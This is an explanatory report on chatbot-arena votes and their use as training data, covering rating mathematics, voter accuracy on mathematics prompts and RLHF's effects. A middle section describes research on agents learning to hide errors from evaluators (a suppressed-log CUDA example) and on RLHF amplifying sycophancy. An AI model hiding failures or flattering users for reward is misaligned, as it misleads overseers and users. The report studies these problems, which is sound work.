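# Crowd voters judging AI answers whose correctness they cannot verify

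## How an arena vote is cast and how it becomes training data

A chatbot arena is a website where two anonymous language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same prompt and a volunteer votes for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. The best-known arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university project centred at UC Berkeley. In *Chatbot Arena*, its founders Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes from the first week. The project later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By spring 2025, volunteers had cast more than 3 million votes on the site.

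Arena votes are used to rank models, and they are also shared with developers, who can train new models on them. Both uses are less reliable when a prompt has a right answer that the voter does not know. An answer is correct if it agrees with a known solution, passes a test suite or matches checkable facts, whatever the voter thinks of it. A vote records only which answer the voter preferred, not whether that answer was correct or whether the voter could tell.

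### Casting the vote

According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a volunteer types any prompt into a text box, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers without names. The volunteer then chooses answer A, answer B, a tie, or "both bad". Arena reveals which model wrote each answer only after the vote. Votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking.

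A volunteer who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair of models, but few do. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, so most votes followed a single exchange. The average answer was 269 tokens long, very roughly 200 words of English.

After a vote, the volunteer can continue the conversation with two new models. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as context (LMArena, 2025), so a wrong answer that wins becomes part of what they work from. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds, and one session included 118 votes.

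Arena does not ask voters to explain their choice, show that they checked anything, or give any sign of expertise. The main fields that LMArena lists for its public data include the conversation, the winner, the prompt's category, and counts of tokens and formatting marks. A researcher could not tell from these fields how carefully, if at all, a voter checked the answers.

Chiang and colleagues made this choice deliberately because they wanted as little friction as possible and doubted that a large, changing crowd could apply one grading rubric consistently. They also point out that many complex tasks have no definitive ground truth. That argument is good for a wedding toast or a holiday plan, where the preference of the person who asked is close to what should be measured, but much weaker for a tax calculation. Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between crowd votes and expert raters,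 but agreement can be high on average even if voters are often wrong on the minority of prompts that need checking.

The platform has had some quality control from early on. Chiang and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares the votes from one internet address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags addresses that deviate. Such a test can expose manipulation, but because it only compares voters with each other, it does not measure whether anyone looked for the right answer.

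### From votes to a rating

A simple win percentage would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry rating: one score per model, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If model A has score ξ_A and model B has score ξ_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

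The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the votes cast most probable. Only the differences between scores affect that probability, so adding the same number to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, a rule that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out when the organisers gave up their original Elo system. Elo, a chess rating system, updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve better than it suits a fixed language model, and the organisers already had the full history of votes to fit at once.

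Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the chess scale, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant. With R for the converted rating, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If a model wins 74% of its votes against another, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. The base-10 logarithm of those odds is about 0.454, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of about 182 points. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%.

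The gaps at the top of the table are far smaller. LMArena's open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with a sample table fitted to votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1061. On the 400-point scale, that 63-point gap means the leader should beat the tenth-placed model in about 59% of decided votes. The 26-point gap between first and second place corresponds to 54%. A voting habit that shifts a few percent of votes towards one model can therefore change its place on the leaderboard.

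The rating formula does not include correctness, so a model can earn the same 182-point lead either because its answers are right more often or because they are more pleasant to read. Arena offers style control, which adjusts the ratings for length and formatting, but this adjustment also uses no information about which answers were right.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. It presents this openness as a strength, saying in its *FAQ* that its evaluations should reflect "not just expert opinion". The voters' prompts give a more concrete picture of who they are.

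In July 2025 LMArena released 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast in its text arena between 17 April and 25 July. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed all of them in *Who Defines "Best"?*. Answer A won 35.8% of the time and answer B 36.7%, so position on the screen made little difference overall. The remaining 27.5% were ties, including votes for "both bad". The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English.

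Jung and colleagues used a language model to summarise each prompt, grouped the summaries into 400 clusters and sorted the clusters into broader topics, partly by hand. Programming and software development account for about 30% of the prompts. Jung and colleagues read this as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are over-represented, which is plausible, though the data don't record users' professions. Another 8,035 prompts, about 6% of the total, carry the platform's mathematics tag. Filtering these with a language model for questions with one verifiable answer left 2,773.

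Many of the votes are on questions where an answer can be plainly wrong, and most of those questions are about code. The rest cover topics such as fiction, travel, marketing and recipes, where the importance of correctness ranges from essential to irrelevant.

### What the voter knows

The same click on "A is better" can come from a voter who doesn't know enough to check the answers, one who could check but doesn't, or one who knew the answer before asking.

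A voter who asks whether two medicines interact, or how to prove a theorem, usually asks because they do not know the answer. If the two answers contradict each other, the voter learns that at least one is wrong but not which. They can still vote, and nothing on the screen discourages it. They have to judge each answer by whether its explanation is coherent, how sure it sounds, and how much work seems to have gone into it.

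In other cases, voters could check an answer but don't. Surge AI gives an example in a critique of LMArena, where it also disputes 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. The company sells human feedback to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. In its example, a voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9 by 13 inch rectangular pan over one that correctly explained that they differ. The voter could have checked this with a calculator or by comparing the two pans. The round pan covers about 64 square inches (π times 4.5 squared) and the rectangular one covers 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds over 80% more batter.

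Surge AI says the false answer won because it looked more confident, and claims that voters skim for about two seconds. It gives no measurement to support that figure, and its explanation of this vote is a guess because the data don't include voters' reasons. The voter may have forgotten how to calculate the area of a circle, which would make this an example of missing knowledge. Whether a voter can tell which answer is correct depends on effort as much as on education. A programmer comparing two programs can run both, which may take several minutes, or pick the one with tidier comments.

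Some voters already know the answer and want to see whether the models do. Jung and colleagues found the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" 205 times in the 2025 data, with minor variations in wording. Language models became notorious for getting it wrong, and nearly everyone who asks it is testing them. When one model answers three and the other answers two, these voters can immediately spot the error. Their votes are probably the most reliable evidence of correctness in the collection, but they cover a narrow and repetitive set of puzzles.

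The release also includes over 1,000 prompts that have no right answer because they consist only of a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters named a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole release, even though two replies to a greeting seldom differ in any way that matters. Jung and colleagues regard such choices as arbitrary. The choices at least suggest that many people will pick a winner even when they have very little basis for doing so.

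Nobody knows what share of votes comes from each of these situations. The prompt gives at most a hint about which one applies, and the same person can be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. The difference matters because more time or a small incentive might help a voter who skips an easy check but would do little for one who cannot follow the proof.

### From votes to a training signal

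Anyone can download arena votes from the public releases. Developers also submit unreleased models to Arena under code names, and Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the company shares conversation data from these tests to help providers improve their models. The policy does not prescribe how providers should use the data. Access to arena data is uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined, based on the number of battles each provider's models appeared in. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

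The standard method for turning such votes into training has two stages. A developer first trains a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how well people would like the answer. Its training data are pairs of answers with a label for the winner. The mathematics is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that each answer now gets a score instead of each model. For a prompt x with winning answer y_w and losing answer y_l, training minimises

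$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

where r is the reward. Suppose the two cake-pan answers start with equal scores. The formula then gives the actual outcome of the vote a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training lifts the winner's score to one point above the loser's, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The adjustment therefore pushes the score of the false answer up and that of the true answer down. A single vote barely changes a large reward model. What accumulates over many thousands of votes is whatever the winners tend to have in common, which will include accuracy where voters detect it and may include length, layout or tone.

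The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the language model may otherwise produce odd text that scores well. No person needs to read these answers, and the voters never saw them. Their votes affect this stage only through the reward model's scores.

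Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without changing the language model. The system generates N answers, say 16, and keeps the one with the highest reward. If 15 are correct but the incorrect one has the highest reward, the user receives the incorrect one. A larger N makes the system more likely to generate a good answer, but also more likely to generate a bad one that scores well.

Singh and colleagues use "best-of-N" for a different practice, in which a provider privately tests several versions of a model on the arena and publishes only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. This practice lets votes shape the product without a reward model, since the provider can release the version voters liked most.

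Developers can also use arena data for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Much of that gain could come from familiarity with the kind of prompt that arena users write, so the result shows that the data are valuable to a developer but not what the votes themselves contribute.

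Companies seldom explain how they tune a model for voters, but in one case the aim is on record. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard that differed from the public release. LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

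## What theory predicts when voters cannot check

A vote carries information about accuracy only when one answer is right and the other is wrong (a mixed pair). When both are right or both are wrong, the voter may still prefer one for another reason, such as clarity or length. How much arena votes reward correctness therefore depends on how often mixed pairs come up and how voters judge them.

### One vote on a mixed pair

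Let the checking rate c be the share of mixed pairs in which the voter identifies the correct answer by its content and votes for it. In the remaining pairs the voter goes by appearance, which here means everything else: tone, length, layout or a plain guess. Let s be the probability that the correct answer wins one of these votes. Its overall probability of winning is then

$$P(\text{correct answer wins}) = c + (1 - c)\,s$$

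If s is 0.5, appearance gives no hint about which answer is right. s could be higher, because a model that gets a problem right may also explain it better, or lower, for example if wrong answers leave out the qualifications that make right ones tedious to read.

Suppose the correct answer wins 74% of votes on mixed pairs, the rate in one set of real arena votes. Solving the formula for c gives c = (0.74 − s)/(1 − s). If s is 0.5, voters check 48% of the pairs. If s is 0.6, they check only 35%. If s is 0.74, c is zero, so nobody checks and the correct answers win on appearance alone. All of these explanations produce the same win rate, so collecting more votes would not distinguish them. An experimenter could help distinguish them by presenting the same right and wrong answers in several styles, which would change s and leave c roughly unchanged.

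The model is crude. It counts voters as not having checked if they work through the problem but make a mistake, or if they spot the error but vote for the friendlier answer anyway. Both numbers are also averages over very different prompts. For example, c is near 1 for counting the letters in "strawberry" and probably near 0 for a research-level proof.

A more general model has the same difficulty. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a vote (the natural logarithm of the odds) as

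$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value the voter would find after careful thought, β is the attention the voter pays to it, and η is a default pull towards one answer, from its format or position on the screen. Xing proves that for any assumed values and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed votes exactly. A richer statistical model or a larger sample of the same kind of vote cannot remove this ambiguity.

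Voters may split 50–50 over two lasagne recipes because the recipes are about equally good, or over two proofs, one valid and one worthless, because nobody can find the faulty step. Xing describes the first kind of comparison as hard because the options are close in quality, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both as a small difference in quality.

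Other measurements, such as response times, could help tell them apart. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer, while their response times carried some. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is very different from judging proofs, though, and a quick vote on a proof could just as easily come from someone who never read it.

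### Two models on a leaderboard

Suppose model A answers 90% of prompts correctly and model B 80%, with independent errors. Both are right on 72% of prompts and both are wrong on 2%. Only A is right on 18% and only B on 8%, so 26% of prompts produce mixed pairs, with one correct answer and one wrong one. Suppose also that B writes more attractively and wins 60% of the votes based on appearance, regardless of which answer is correct.

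If voters check 30% of mixed pairs, A's win rate is the sum of three parts. A wins 40% of the votes on the 74% of prompts where the pair is not mixed, which is 29.6% of all votes. Checked mixed pairs add 0.3 × 18%, or 5.4%, and unchecked mixed pairs add 0.7 × 26% × 0.4, or about 7.3%. The total is 42.3%, which puts A about 54 rating points behind, although it is the more accurate model. For comparison, 63 points separated first place from tenth in the 2025 arena table.

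The table below repeats the calculation for other checking rates and for a harder set of prompts, on which A is right 60% of the time and B 40%.

| Checking rate | A's win rate, accuracy 90% against 80% | A's rating lead | A's win rate, accuracy 60% against 40% | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | −70 | 40.0% | −70 |
| 0.3 | 42.3% | −54 | 44.6% | −38 |
| 0.6 | 44.6% | −38 | 49.1% | −6 |
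| 1 | 47.6% | −17 | 55.2% | +36 |

On the easier prompts, A trails even when every voter checks every mixed pair. Checking can change the result only where exactly one model is right, and B's style still decides the other 74% of these prompts. If two answers are both correct, it is reasonable to prefer the one that is easier to read, and a ranking of preferences should reflect that. Such a ranking can therefore differ from a ranking of accuracy even when voters are perfectly diligent. As models improve, fewer pairs are mixed, unless the models also become much less likely to fail on the same prompts. Style should then count for more at the top of a leaderboard on ordinary prompts than it did when models were often wrong.

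The result depends on how voters judge pairs that are not mixed. A tie counts as half a win, so if diligent voters called every such pair a tie, A would win 55% and lead by about 35 points. If they called about a third of them ties, A would only draw level. If 27.5% of all votes were ties, as in Arena's 2025 release, and all of those ties were on such pairs, A would lead by about 2 points.

Uneven attention can also distort a ranking even when voters have no style bias. Xing gives an example with three items, where A is better than B and B is better than C. In one version, A wins 60% of its votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C, perhaps because C's faults only stand out next to B. The majority favours the better item in every pair. But if each pair meets 100 times, A gets 120 wins and B gets 128, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

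Real votes show some evidence of such inconsistencies. Xing took 15,001 decided votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena and measured what share of the pattern no set of scores could reproduce. The share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where such inconsistencies arose only by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half wins, and mixing many prompts and voters could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

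In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that decided votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied, based on 1.8 million Arena votes. This fits the attention account less well, because that account predicts weaker majorities between models that are hard to tell apart. Correcting for the extra decisiveness hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so distortions of this kind are probably a minor problem in practice.

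A consistent advantage in style is more worrying because it doesn't make the votes inconsistent. If a model's style raises its log-odds of winning by the same amount against every opponent, that amount becomes part of its score. The Bradley-Terry formula can then fit the votes perfectly, and a test like Xing's would not detect the advantage.

### Why more voters may not help

The classic argument that a large crowd can make up for its members' ignorance is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It assumes that a group votes by majority on a question with one correct answer, that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1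 as voters are added (keeping the number odd). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

If p is below one half, the theorem predicts that a majority becomes less likely to be correct as the group grows. Suppose each voter is right 40% of the time. A group of 101 will cast about 40 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correct majority needs 51 votes, about two standard deviations above the average, so the group is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter picked at random.

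On a mixed pair, p is c + (1 − c)s. It falls to 0.4 if a fifth of voters check (c = 0.2) and the correct answer wins only a quarter of the remaining votes (s = 0.25). If 30% of voters check, the wrong answer needs more than 71% of the other votes to gain a majority, and if half of them check, it can at best draw. So a modest amount of checking keeps the theorem from reversing, unless the wrong answer looks much better than the correct one.

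Such an advantage is quite possible on particular questions. Many people share the same misconceptions, and someone who judges two answers against a false belief will feel that they have checked them and will reliably pick the wrong one. An arena is exposed to this because the person who writes the prompt usually also judges the answers. A user who mistakenly believes that an event happened, and asks why, will probably not vote for the answer that says it didn't.

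The independence assumption is also doubtful. Secret voting stops voters from influencing each other, but they still see the same evidence, so a convincing invented reference in a wrong answer can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes are more plausibly independent once we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, such as the exact question and the evidence they share. It adds that in some cases defined this narrowly, the evidence will almost certainly point the wrong way and most voters will get the answer wrong.

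Average accuracy can hide these cases. Suppose voters are right 70% of the time on two thirds of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is 60%, and at that accuracy Condorcet's formula gives a group of 101 a 98% chance of being right. But the group would be right on almost all of the first kind of question and about 2% of the second, or 67% overall. Adding voters would not raise that figure, because the majority is already right on almost all of the first kind and would become more likely to be wrong on the second.

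A chatbot arena usually gets one vote per prompt, so it is not a jury in this sense. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena at the COLM conference in San Francisco that also worked this way. The organisers counted votes only from people who had had time to read both answers, and planted pairs in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. This is good evidence that they were reading, but an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong one.

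With one vote per prompt, no majority forms on any question. A prompt on which 40% of people would choose correctly contributes 0.4 of a correct vote on average, and one on which 90% would do so contributes 0.9. The rating averages over all prompts, and a prompt's contribution doesn't jump when the share of people who would choose correctly crosses one half, so a few misleading questions do limited damage.

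The errors don't cancel out as votes accumulate. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 80%, 10,000 votes at a checking rate of 0.3 would put A behind by 54 points, with a margin of error of about 7. More votes would shrink the margin of error but not the 54-point gap. A leaderboard's confidence interval accounts for chance in who voted on what, but not for a difference between preference and correctness.

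More votes do help if neither model has an advantage in appearance. In the example, the more accurate model, A, then wins 50% of votes plus 5 percentage points times the checking rate. It is therefore ahead however rarely people check, but its lead may be too small to see. With a checking rate of 0.3, A wins 51.5% of votes, and it takes about 4,400 votes for its margin above 50% to reach twice the standard error. With a checking rate of 0.1, A wins 50.5%, and it takes about 40,000. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the checking rate, so a third of the checking requires nine times the votes. Xing derives the same law for attention in general, and concludes that a few careful comparisons can be worth more than many careless ones.

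### From a small bias to a trained habit

Training on votes can bring back the sudden change at one half that a leaderboard avoids. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can learn which kind of answer voters prefer on a particular kind of question, including kinds that most voters get wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimising for a reward changes a model's answers. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its central result applies to any trait of an answer. In the ideal solution of the usual RLHF problem, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^{kr}, where r is the reward and k is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A trait becomes more common if the average value of e^{kr} is higher for answers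 that have it than for answers that lack it. When optimisation is gentle, this condition is met if the average reward is higher for answers with the trait.

Suppose a language model answers some kind of question wrongly 20% of the time, and 60% of voters prefer the wrong answer when they see both. If the reward model learns this preference exactly, it scores wrong answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The odds of a wrong answer start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by 1.5 to the power k:

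- with k = 1, the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 27%;
- with k = 5, it rises to 65%;
- with k = 10, it rises to 94%.

Best-of-N sampling can be just as severe. If every wrong answer scores slightly above every right one, the best of 16 is right only when all 16 are right, which happens about 3% of the time. Only 60% of voters preferred the wrong answer, but strong optimisation amplifies that preference much as a very large jury would. If 60% had preferred the right answer, the same process would have made errors rarer.

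Shapira and colleagues also find that the effect is limited when the language model almost never produces the wrong answer, because optimisation then has little to amplify. Rewarding correct answers more on average does not fully prevent the effect. Strong optimisation concentrates on the highest scores, so a few wrong answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the average.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

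So far the voter has seen both answers in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF would teach a system if the feedback came from people who see less, such as a user who reads a chatbot's summary of web pages but not the pages themselves.

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees some observations and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator estimates how good it was by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Given two courses of events, the evaluator is more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate, following the Bradley-Terry curve. Such an evaluator is called Boltzmann-rational. The training process wrongly treats the evaluator as having seen everything. Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited feedback and, for their main result, that the same events always produce the same observations.

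Under these assumptions RLHF selects the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, on average, instead of the behaviour that is best. Two kinds of failure can follow:

- Deceptive inflation means that the system increases the evaluator's overestimation of its work and looks better as a result. It does not require any intention to deceive.
- Overjustification means that the system reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work, but at a cost that makes the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

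They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF selects behaviour that is not truly the best and would not have selected the truly best behaviour. The selected behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

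Their main example is a software agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that depends on it. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages, in which case the log still shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures and subtracts a further r points for them.

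With r = 5 and a 50% chance of success, installing openly yields 11 points half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5. Hiding errors yields 11 or −9, an average of 1, so the agent should install openly.

To the evaluator, a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean a hidden failure, worth −9, or that the agent stopped after installing the driver, worth 1. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 30% likely, the log seems to be worth 0.3 × (−9) + 0.7 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. On average, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for installing with errors visible, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them.

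In general, the agent learns to hide errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop after the driver, the log will show nothing about CUDA, and a suspicious evaluator will punish that. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway and fail visibly, so that it doesn't seem to be hiding something.

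Lang and colleagues also ask whether a training process could correct for the evaluator's limited view. Given an exact model of what the evaluator believes after each observation, it could interpret the feedback properly and sometimes recover what the evaluator values. In other cases some ambiguity remains however much data is collected, because two sets of values that differ only in ways that never affect the evaluator's estimates will produce the same choices. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF failed every time. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

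An arena voter is in a somewhat different position, because they can see the whole of a text answer but may be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case. One of their examples is a person who can read every line of a proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. They describe an outcome by its features, such as correctness, and distinguish the features it has from those the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's judgement is the sum of the believed features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it.

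A voter might value correctness at 10 points and polish at 2. One proof is correct but clumsy, and the voter gives it a 40% chance of being right. The other is wrong but polished, and the voter gives it a 70% chance. If the voter could check the proofs, they would score 10 and 2. Without checking, the voter expects 4 points from the first and 9 from the second (7 for correctness and 2 for polish), and so will usually choose the wrong proof despite caring far more about correctness than polish.

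If a developer knew what the voter believed, the vote would be useful evidence that the voter values correctness. Lang and Forré give the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system given their belief that the hand was grasping the ball could infer that they approve of grasping, and learn to grasp.

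The correction works only if voters' beliefs vary enough. If voters took every polished proof to be correct and every clumsy one to be wrong, nobody could tell from their votes whether they valued correctness or polish. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. They also suggest using large AI models to represent what an evaluator believes, but they had not tested this.

This theory is hard to apply to an arena for several reasons. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. Their theory also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, whereas an arena pools votes from many people who know different things. It does not estimate how often voters hold false beliefs about the answers they compare. Arena's public data do not record those beliefs, so a developer who wanted to apply the correction would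 have to ask voters what they thought was true as well as which answer they liked.

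## How often the wrong answer wins a real vote

Wrong answers that won are easiest to count in mathematics, because many of its questions have a single result that researchers can check. In the most direct count, Jung and colleagues checked the answers to the 2,773 mathematics prompts in Arena's 2025 release that had a definite answer. When exactly one of the two answers was right, voters chose it 74% of the time.

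### Counting wins on mathematics prompts

The volunteers wrote these prompts themselves, so there was no answer key. Jung and colleagues gave each prompt and both answers to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect and explain why. They kept only the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed. In the table below, the number of pairs and the share with two wrong answers are calculated from the percentages Jung and colleagues report.

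| Answers in the pair | Share of prompts | Number of pairs | What voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67% | about 1,436 | named a winner in 56% |
| Only one right | 23% | about 493 | chose the right answer in 74% |
| Both wrong | 10% | about 214 | not reported |

The right answer won about 365 of the 493 mixed pairs and failed to win about 128. Those 128 pairs are 26% of the mixed pairs but 6% of all 2,143 prompts.

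Both percentages are fair measures of how often the wrong answer wins. A wrong answer beat a right one in 26% of the votes where voters could make that mistake, and in 6% of all votes on this kind of prompt. The 6% depends heavily on the models. Because 77% of the pairs gave voters no chance to make this mistake, even voters who tossed a coin every time would have produced a figure of only 11.5%. If every model got every question right, the figure would be zero however careless the voters were. The 26% is therefore the better guide to how well voters judge, and the 6% is the better guide to how much of the vote data favors a wrong answer over a right one.

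A wrong answer can also win against another wrong answer. Jung and colleagues don't report how often voters picked a winner in those pairs. Even if they always picked one, wrong answers would have won at most 16% of the votes on these prompts.

### Ties

Jung and colleagues do not say whether the 74% excludes ties, which affects both percentages. They report that voters named a winner in 56% of pairs with two right answers, and that total must include ties. If the 74% was calculated the same way, some of the 128 pairs were ties or votes for "both bad". If half of them were, the wrong answer won only 13% of mixed pairs and 3% of all prompts, and the right answer won 85% of the votes that named a winner. Assuming appearance gave no hint about which answer was right, an 85% win rate would imply a checking rate of 70%, compared with 48% for a win rate of 74%.

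If Jung and colleagues removed ties before calculating the 74%, the wrong answer won 26% of the decided votes rather than 26% of all 493. At the whole release's tie rate of 27.5%, voters would have picked a winner in about 357 of the 493 votes, and the wrong answer would have won about 93 of those, or 4% of all prompts. The 6% is therefore an upper limit under either reading.

### How far to trust the graders

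The two graders disagreed on 630 prompts, or 23% of those with a definite answer. In each case, either one grader made a mistake or the question was less definite than it had seemed. If all the disagreements were mistakes, and the graders made them independently, each grader would have been wrong on about 13% of the prompts, and both would have been wrong on nearly 2%, or about 47 of the 2,773. Language models often share weaknesses, so the real number of joint mistakes could be higher. Joint mistakes matter here because there are only 493 mixed pairs.

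Random grading mistakes would make the voters seem less accurate than they are. If the graders swapped the right and wrong answers in 5% of the mixed pairs, the voters' true success rate would be about 77%. But voters and graders may both mistake a polished wrong solution for a correct one, which would make the voters seem more accurate than they are. Jung and colleagues compared their model labels with human ones in a separate analysis of political prompts and found fairly good agreement. They report no such check for the mathematics.

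The 630 excluded prompts are probably harder on average, and voters may do worse on them. If half of them were mixed pairs and voters chose the right answer in only 60% of those, that would add 126 failures. The ceiling of 6% would then rise to about 9% of all 2,773 prompts. These numbers are only illustrative, but the published figure could easily be too low for the full set.

Jung and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. They do not say what they ranked, but it was probably the models, once by accuracy and once by win rate, since they mention that the model minimax-m1 came fourth for accuracy. Given their other figures, a correlation between individual votes and correctness across all 2,143 pairs would have to be below 0.5, because in most pairs the two answers did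 not differ in correctness.

If the 0.71 does compare models, the more accurate ones tended to win more mathematics votes, so the mathematics ranking could help people choose a model. That ranking can differ from the overall one. Minimax-m1, for example, was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. The 0.71 does not show that voters recognised the right answers, because those answers may also have been better explained.

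### Why 74% is respectable

Guessing cannot explain a success rate of 74%. With 493 votes, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a true rate of 50% is far outside the range. If ties count in the total, guessers would have chosen the right answer less than half the time. The voters were unpaid volunteers who gave no reasons and faced no penalty for mistakes, yet their votes on mixed pairs still favoured the right answer. Right answers could have won some of these votes by looking better, as the checking-rate model allows, but the votes would still help to rank models by accuracy.

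Some votes for a wrong answer may also have been sensible. A student who asks how to solve an equation might learn more from a clear method with a slip in the last line than from a correct number with no working. Voters are asked which answer is better, but a grader who looks only at the result would count a vote for the clear method as a failure.

The mistakes Jung and colleagues describe look less defensible. When they inspected the data, they found that users chose wrong answers on problems with complex formulas and on calculations that require precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. They don't give numbers for each type. A 20% discount followed by another 10% saves 28%, but an answer of 30% looks right at a glance. Most people could check this with a calculator, so at least some of these votes probably reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of knowledge.

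### Choosing between two right answers

Voters named a winner in about 800 pairs where both answers were right, more than twice the number of pairs in which they picked a right answer over a wrong one. So most of the votes that favored one model over another on these prompts had nothing to do with whether the answer was correct.

To find out what might have decided the votes, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 identify six styles of explanation and tag each answer with those that applied. Half of the winning answers were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a rich structure, such as numbered steps or tables. Conciseness and elaboration are close to opposites, so neither seems to be a reliable way to win. Without the same percentages for the losing answers, we also can't tell whether any of these styles helped, because the losers may have used them just as often.

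Jung and colleagues also measured how much the two answers in a pair overlapped in style, dividing the number of styles the answers shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, a concise, structured answer and an elaborate, structured one share one style out of three, a score of 0.33. The average was 0.3 for pairs in which both answers were right and voters named a winner, and 0.5 for answers paired at random. They suggest that one answer may have won because its style stood out.

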